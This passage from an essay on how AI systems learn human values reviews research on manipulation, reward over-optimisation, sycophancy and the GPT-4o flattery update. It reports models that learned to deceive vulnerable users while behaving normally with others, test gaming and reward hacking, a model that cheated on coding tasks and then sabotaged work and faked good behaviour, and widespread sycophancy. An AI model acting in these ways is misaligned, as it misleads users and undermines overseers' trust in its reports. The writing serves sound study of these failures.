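Kanwal and Tran would instead judge how a person's values develop over time. They consider influence acceptable if it keeps her values coherent, rests on accurate beliefs, stays within limits that prevent manipulation, leaves her more able to act, and has her endorsement on reflection. These conditions seem to separate the quartets from most video feeds. The last is the hardest to apply, because by the time Ana rates the feed 9, she may endorse its influence on reflection and think her earlier self was missing out.

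The incentive to influence people appeared in experiments in 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, a model could learn to identify those users and behave normally with the rest. Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of training rewards but doesn't measure how much real people change.

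Later studies looked at real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study measured agreement with political positions, which is close to what people want from a government but is weak evidence of their tastes or deeper values.

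In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed their relationships or lifestyle, and the risk rose over the period studied. The team did not follow users to see whether their values changed. They did find that users rated the riskier conversations more highly, which matters a great deal for designers who train on ratings.

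### Responses under ideal conditions

Perhaps a system should go by the responses Ana would have under ideal conditions, rather than her present or later ones. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as the goal for a very powerful AI system. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

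The system would extrapolate everyone's volition in a similar way, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The third condition is meant to exclude desires that people reject. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the desire if his hatred faded, the system should ignore that desire. The fourth is needed because people develop by dealing with one another, so a prediction of what each would conclude alone would be a poor guide.

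Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means it could go in several directions, muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short, but other results might seem incomprehensible to him. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance and spread should reduce the weight of an extrapolated "yes" much faster than that of an extrapolated "no".

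To combine people's volitions, the system would look for coherence, meaning strong agreement not countered by strong disagreement. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Low-income students would do better under this rule than under Borda count, but the system would have to know how strongly people feel, which it can't learn from pooled comparisons. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should consult a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

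The proposal has a circularity problem. There are many ways to idealise Ana, and somebody has to decide which is right. She could learn every fact about factory farming by reading statistics or by visiting a slaughterhouse. She could spend a year in a monastery before or after a year at a trading firm, and the order could change what she ends up wanting. A designer who makes these choices herself puts her own values into the specification, which learning from data was meant to avoid.

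Yudkowsky proposes that volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But Ana's wishes about how to idealise her, like her other wishes, can rest on ignorance or conflict with each other. If the system uses her present wishes, it can't correct mistakes in them. To use the wishes she would have after idealisation, it would first need a procedure for idealising her, which is what her wishes were supposed to determine.

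Requiring the idealised Ana to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because many procedures would pass this test, including some that we would call brainwashing. Ana may be glad that she went to the monastery first, but if she had gone to the trading firm first, she might be equally glad of that. A cult member may also approve of the methods that recruited him.

Defenders can reply that the choice of procedure, like the choice between reward functions that fit the same data, matters only where the candidates lead to different decisions. Whichever procedure Ana uses to reflect, she probably won't conclude that the universe should consist of paperclips. This reply fits Yudkowsky's plan to act only where volitions cohere and to leave open what they don't settle. No one knows how much the plan would leave open, and the procedures may lead to different conclusions in the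 cases where we most want guidance, such as how to weigh animals' interests against our own.

Another doubt is whether idealised responses define value at all. Lewis held that something can be a value only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives the example of someone who cares a great deal about having a spotless home but doubts that it is of great value. She concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an account of our ordinary concept of value, but that it might still work as a proposal to reform the concept. An AI designer who makes idealised responses the target is likewise recommending a new use of the word "value", and should give people a reason to adopt it.

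Svavarsdóttir also suggests why a correct prediction might not be enough. Someone who asks whether her career is worthwhile may want to think and feel her way through the question as well as get an answer. Being told the answer by an oracle would be as unwelcome as being told who the murderer is on the first page of a thriller. A system that computed Ana's extrapolated volition and acted on it might get everything right and still take away a chance she values to work through such questions herself. It could avoid this by leaving them to her, which is easier when they concern her own career than when they affect everyone.

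### The moral graph

Designers can also ask actual people which values they consider wiser, instead of predicting what idealised people would want. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a procedure for this called moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be intimate and open at the right time. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because it reflects what she cherishes about the friendship.

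The procedure has three steps:

1. Participants read a question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. A language model interviews each participant about what a good answer should take into account, and writes the result on a "values card". The cards are much more specific than words like "freedom" or "tradition". One asks whether the chatbot can help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Another asks whether it can encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda.
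3. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.

Each link in the resulting graph records a situation, two cards, and which card participants considered wiser. An AI system could then use the values that rank highest in situations like the one it faces.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often rose to the top of the graph, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

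In that last result, participants seem to have recognised that other people understood something better than they did, whereas in the Pell Grant example the majority's lack of interest buried information that mattered to a minority. Asking a different question may explain much of the difference. A high-income student who would rather not read about grants might still agree that advice on college should consider whether the student can afford it. Participants asked what is "wiser" also have to judge merit, which suits concepts such as "admirable" and "fair" better than a record of what people like.

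The approval figures are encouraging, but they measure how participants felt about the process, not whether the values at the top of the graph are wiser. The sample also came from one country, and the trial did not include training a model on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not well suited to conflicts that are fundamentally about power, in which one side can gain only if the other loses. Edelman and others have since continued the broader programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which applies a similar idea of values to institutions as well as AI systems.

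The graph may also help with changes over time. If participants agree that one value is wiser than another, they are in effect judging which way a person's values should develop, and a designer could use such judgements to distinguish the quartets case from the video feed case. But the judgements come from people who have just talked to a language model about what matters to them. Participants said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They could have said this whether the interview helped them discover values they already held or gave them new ones.

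## Do trained systems learn the value or the rating?

A designer who has decided whose ratings to use must still find out what a system learns from them. The strawberry case suggests that a capable learner will pursue the button press, because the press fits the labels better than the strawberry does. Experiments now bear on this prediction.

Suppose Ana shows a chatbot her poems and rates each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the chatbot learns to praise bad poems. It may have developed a habit of praising because that earned good ratings. Or good ratings may have become its goal, in which case it would also try methods that nobody had rewarded, such as pressing the thumbs-up button itself if it got the chance. The habit and the goal produce the same behavior as long as praise is the only way to get a thumbs-up. Most experiments can detect a drift from the value towards the rating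 but can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Over-optimised reward models

To find out when training against a reward model has gone too far, a developer would need people to rate new answers at every stage, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

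"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. It then optimized a language model against the smaller models, using reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

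The team measured how far optimisation had moved a system from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is the rate of improvement at the start, and *b* is how quickly the smaller model's errors eat into it. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it would go like this:

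| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, but the team compared only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

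Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing the highest scorers partly means choosing answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. When the noise varies as much as the true scores do, each extra point on the reward model brings only half a point of real improvement on average, but the gold score still keeps rising. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as errors that cluster among the highest-scoring answers.

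*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an inaccurate reward model can be harmless, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the best answers, because optimisation leads to those answers.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a system could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. If the pattern continued, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A formula with ln *M* fitted almost as well in some tests, so the exact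 curve is uncertain. Developers can also repeatedly collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the term "rent" for reward that is not reflected in the gold model's score, and finds that frequent checks against the gold model reduce it.

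In all these experiments, the gold model stands in for the raters, so the experiments measure the gap between the raters' judgements and a learned copy of those judgements. An answer that the gold model wrongly scored highly would count as good. The experiments therefore can't detect the error in the strawberry case, where the observer herself mistakes plastic for fruit.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model on legal questions and checking its accuracy directly. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. When the model was tested on 320 questions before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The model had learned to sound like a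 lawyer, which is a clear case of drift towards the rating. A habit of sounding like a lawyer and a goal of earning reward would explain this drift equally well.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If a user attributed a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the real author might still discuss it as Plath's.

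The team then looked for the cause in people's ratings. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 pairs that people had compared, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

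*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to score answers to 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions, so their errors came from being misled by the sycophantic answers, not from wanting their own views confirmed.

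The effect of optimisation on sycophancy was less clear. Best-of-*n* selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from successive stages of training to find the other sources of sycophancy. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how strongly a model favoured its own answer (the lead) and how far the claim shifted that preference (the push). A model changes its answer only if the push is bigger than the lead. A push of 2 changes an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3, even though both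 models gave the user's claim the same weight. Studies that count only changed answers miss this, which may be why they disagree about where sycophancy begins.

Every base model, meaning a model trained so far only to predict text, deferred to claims in the question. Base models also gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. They largely did not give up an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

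Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and a model could easily learn to do so from human writing. Giving way regardless of confidence is harder to justify, because someone who treated an objection as evidence would be slower to abandon the answers they were surest of. Yao and colleagues interpret this behavior as compliance, which fits the view that later training teaches models to please people. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger systems may behave differently.

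*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias in the ratings can grow. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Sycophancy increases if the average of exp(strength × reward) is higher for sycophantic answers than for corrections.

This condition can hold even when corrections get the higher average reward. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and scores 5, so agreeing answers average 0.5. At a strength of 0.2, training reduces agreement from 50% to 49%. At a strength of 1, it raises agreement to 85%, because the exponential gives the charming answers much more weight. A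 developer who tried only low strengths would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model.

Similar flattery can also have different causes inside a model. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three hypothesised kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier given only the model's answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal states separated the three kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Behavioural tests alone may therefore miss important differences, perhaps including the difference between a habit of praise and a goal of earning good ratings.

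### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version, fully released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

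The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of data that had caused it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The chatbot that made up 8K televisions had also scored well on short-term feedback.

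The GPT-4o case is good evidence that ratings from real users can pull a widely used system away from what its developer wants. It isn't a controlled experiment, because several things changed at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's account also gives no indication that GPT-4o had ratings as its goal. But in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that newer agents in one test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked.

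### Deep values and shallow preferences

Sycophancy tests check whether a system has learned to please. Another kind of test checks which of two explanations a system infers from people's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned what she cares about will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

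The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose and then breaks them:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In every choice, a value goes together with a matter of style. For example, the user always prefers a formal AI agent that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice.
2. The model then gets a new choice with the styles swapped, between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice.
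3. The model predicts which agent the user would pick. If it picks the agent that avoids harm, it has followed the value, and if it picks the formal agent, it has followed the style.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the style would score 0, and guessing would give 0.5 because there are two options. The nine models averaged 0.30 over more than 100,000 trials, and every one of them scored below chance. The team also tried asking the models to reason step by step, or telling them outright to go by the deeper value. Here are four of the nine:

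| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| All nine models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Seeing 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Which value the user held mattered more than either. When that value was respect for tradition, the score was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

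The low scores show a real bias towards style, but they don't show that the models were wrong. By design, the value and the style each explain the user's past choices perfectly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. In the human checks, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so the result doesn't show how well people do on the same task as the models. The models also saw the choices in a prompt and did not train on them. The benchmark therefore measures what an already trained model guesses about a stranger, which may differ from what it would learn from millions of ratings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

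When the researchers told the models which values were at stake, the models did well on these checks, as the people did. They seem to have learned what the values mean without using them to explain someone's choices.

### Referring to a value by its name

If models understand value words, a designer may not need to use ratings to specify values. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text how people use "happiness", "honesty" and "cruelty" before anyone trains it to act. Unlike Bostrom's programmer, the designer could therefore use the word "happiness" without first defining it.

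Developers already use written documents to specify values. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which replaces human labels of harmful answers with a written list of principles. The model revises its own answers using the principles, then judges pairs of answers against them to produce preference data for further training. Anthropic now publishes a much longer constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the notation used for indirect specification, the data *D* now include a document, and the learning procedure *L* depends on how well the model understands its language.

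Some people think this overturns much of the older literature on alignment, which often assumed that nobody could convey to a machine what they meant. Current models usually work out what a vague request means, and ask when they can't. They also learned to speak by imitating people, so whatever values they have are likely to resemble human ones. People can hold this view without claiming that alignment is solved. For instance, users can still trick models into ignoring their principles, and nobody has shown that those principles hold up over very long tasks.

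Others reply that the main worry was always the machine's motives. Soares was concerned that a machine could understand its makers and still have no motive to do what they want. In one version of the argument, programmers have to give a system some cruder goal while it is too simple to understand "be good". By the time it understands the phrase, it will judge any change of goal by the cruder goal it already has.

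Language models weaken the argument about timing, since they acquire the concept of goodness first and their goals, if they have any, later. A designer can refer to honesty while the system is still weak enough to correct. But writing the word down doesn't connect it to the system's behaviour. She has to train the system, and training rewards answers that a judge considers honest, whether that judge is a person or a model with a copy of the constitution. "Honest" and "what the judge would call honest" agree on nearly all the training data, so the strawberry problem recurs with the judge as the observer.

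Sharma and colleagues ran a small test of whether naming a value helps. They began the reward model's input with a short conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers, so it evidently encoded some information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect. But the improvement was modest. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model selected sycophantic answers about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, and adding the request closed only part of the gap. Similarly, in the deep-value test, telling models to follow the value raised their average score only from 0.30 to 0.33.

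The GPT-4o episode provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update came out, so the written value did not override the thumbs-up ratings. But one of OpenAI's first remedies was to change the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and the company says this quickly removed much of the harm. The model could evidently follow an instruction against sycophancy even though its training had encouraged it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough and that it needed strong tests of whether models follow them.

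In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and fake good behaviour elsewhere. When its instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the description of the task must have affected what the model learned from them. This supports the optimists' claim that human concepts shape how a model generalises, but it also supports the sceptics, because the reward still determined whether the model cheated.

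Language models have largely removed the difficulty Bostrom described, of defining a value in terms a machine can use. The difficulty Soares described remains, but it is now easier to study, because researchers can name a value, train a language model on ratings that conflict with it, and see whether the model follows the value or the ratings.

### Do these experiments test perceiver-relative concepts?

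Very few of these experiments come close to testing whether a system has learned what a person values. The gold models give an answer the same score whoever is reading it, and the legal questions have correct answers. Most sycophancy tests also concern facts, where the user's opinion should make no difference, so agreement is a fault only because the user is wrong. If Ana says that a soup is too hot for her, a chatbot that agrees isn't being sycophantic.

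Sharma and colleagues' feedback test is an exception. They asked assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, and counted it as sycophancy if an assistant was more positive when the user said she liked the text. They reasoned that a text's quality depends only on its content, which is right for maths but less obvious for poems. If a user says she loves a poem and the assistant then describes it more warmly, the assistant may be flattering her, or it may have correctly inferred that the poem works for her. The measure counts both as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the replies, although whether a reply comes across as fawning seems to depend partly on the person who receives it.

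The deep-value test includes matters of taste but classes them as shallow preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues explain that people can disagree about shallow preferences without anyone being wrong, which is also how most people think of "delicious". If Ana wants an assistant whose manner she finds pleasant, its formality may be most of what matters, and a model that scored 0 on the benchmark could suit her very well. The low scores may even mean that models learn tastes easily. The benchmark can't confirm this because its users are invented, so their choices involve no enjoyment that a model could judge correctly or incorrectly.

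A system that serves everyone the same way can't represent such differences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default personality could suit every preference. Naming a value doesn't solve this either. A constitution can tell a model to recommend food that is delicious to the user, and the model will understand the instruction, but it still needs to learn what Ana enjoys.

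A proper test would need people with different tastes whose ratings sometimes differ from their enjoyment. Suppose Ana likes hot soup best but praises every soup when the cook is in the room. Researchers could train a system on her ratings, tell it when the cook was present, and then let it arrange her dinner. A system that had learned to pursue her ratings would invite the cook, while one that had learned to pursue her enjoyment would serve hot soup whether or not the cook was there. To judge the result, the researchers would need a measure of Ana's enjoyment that didn't rely on those ratings.
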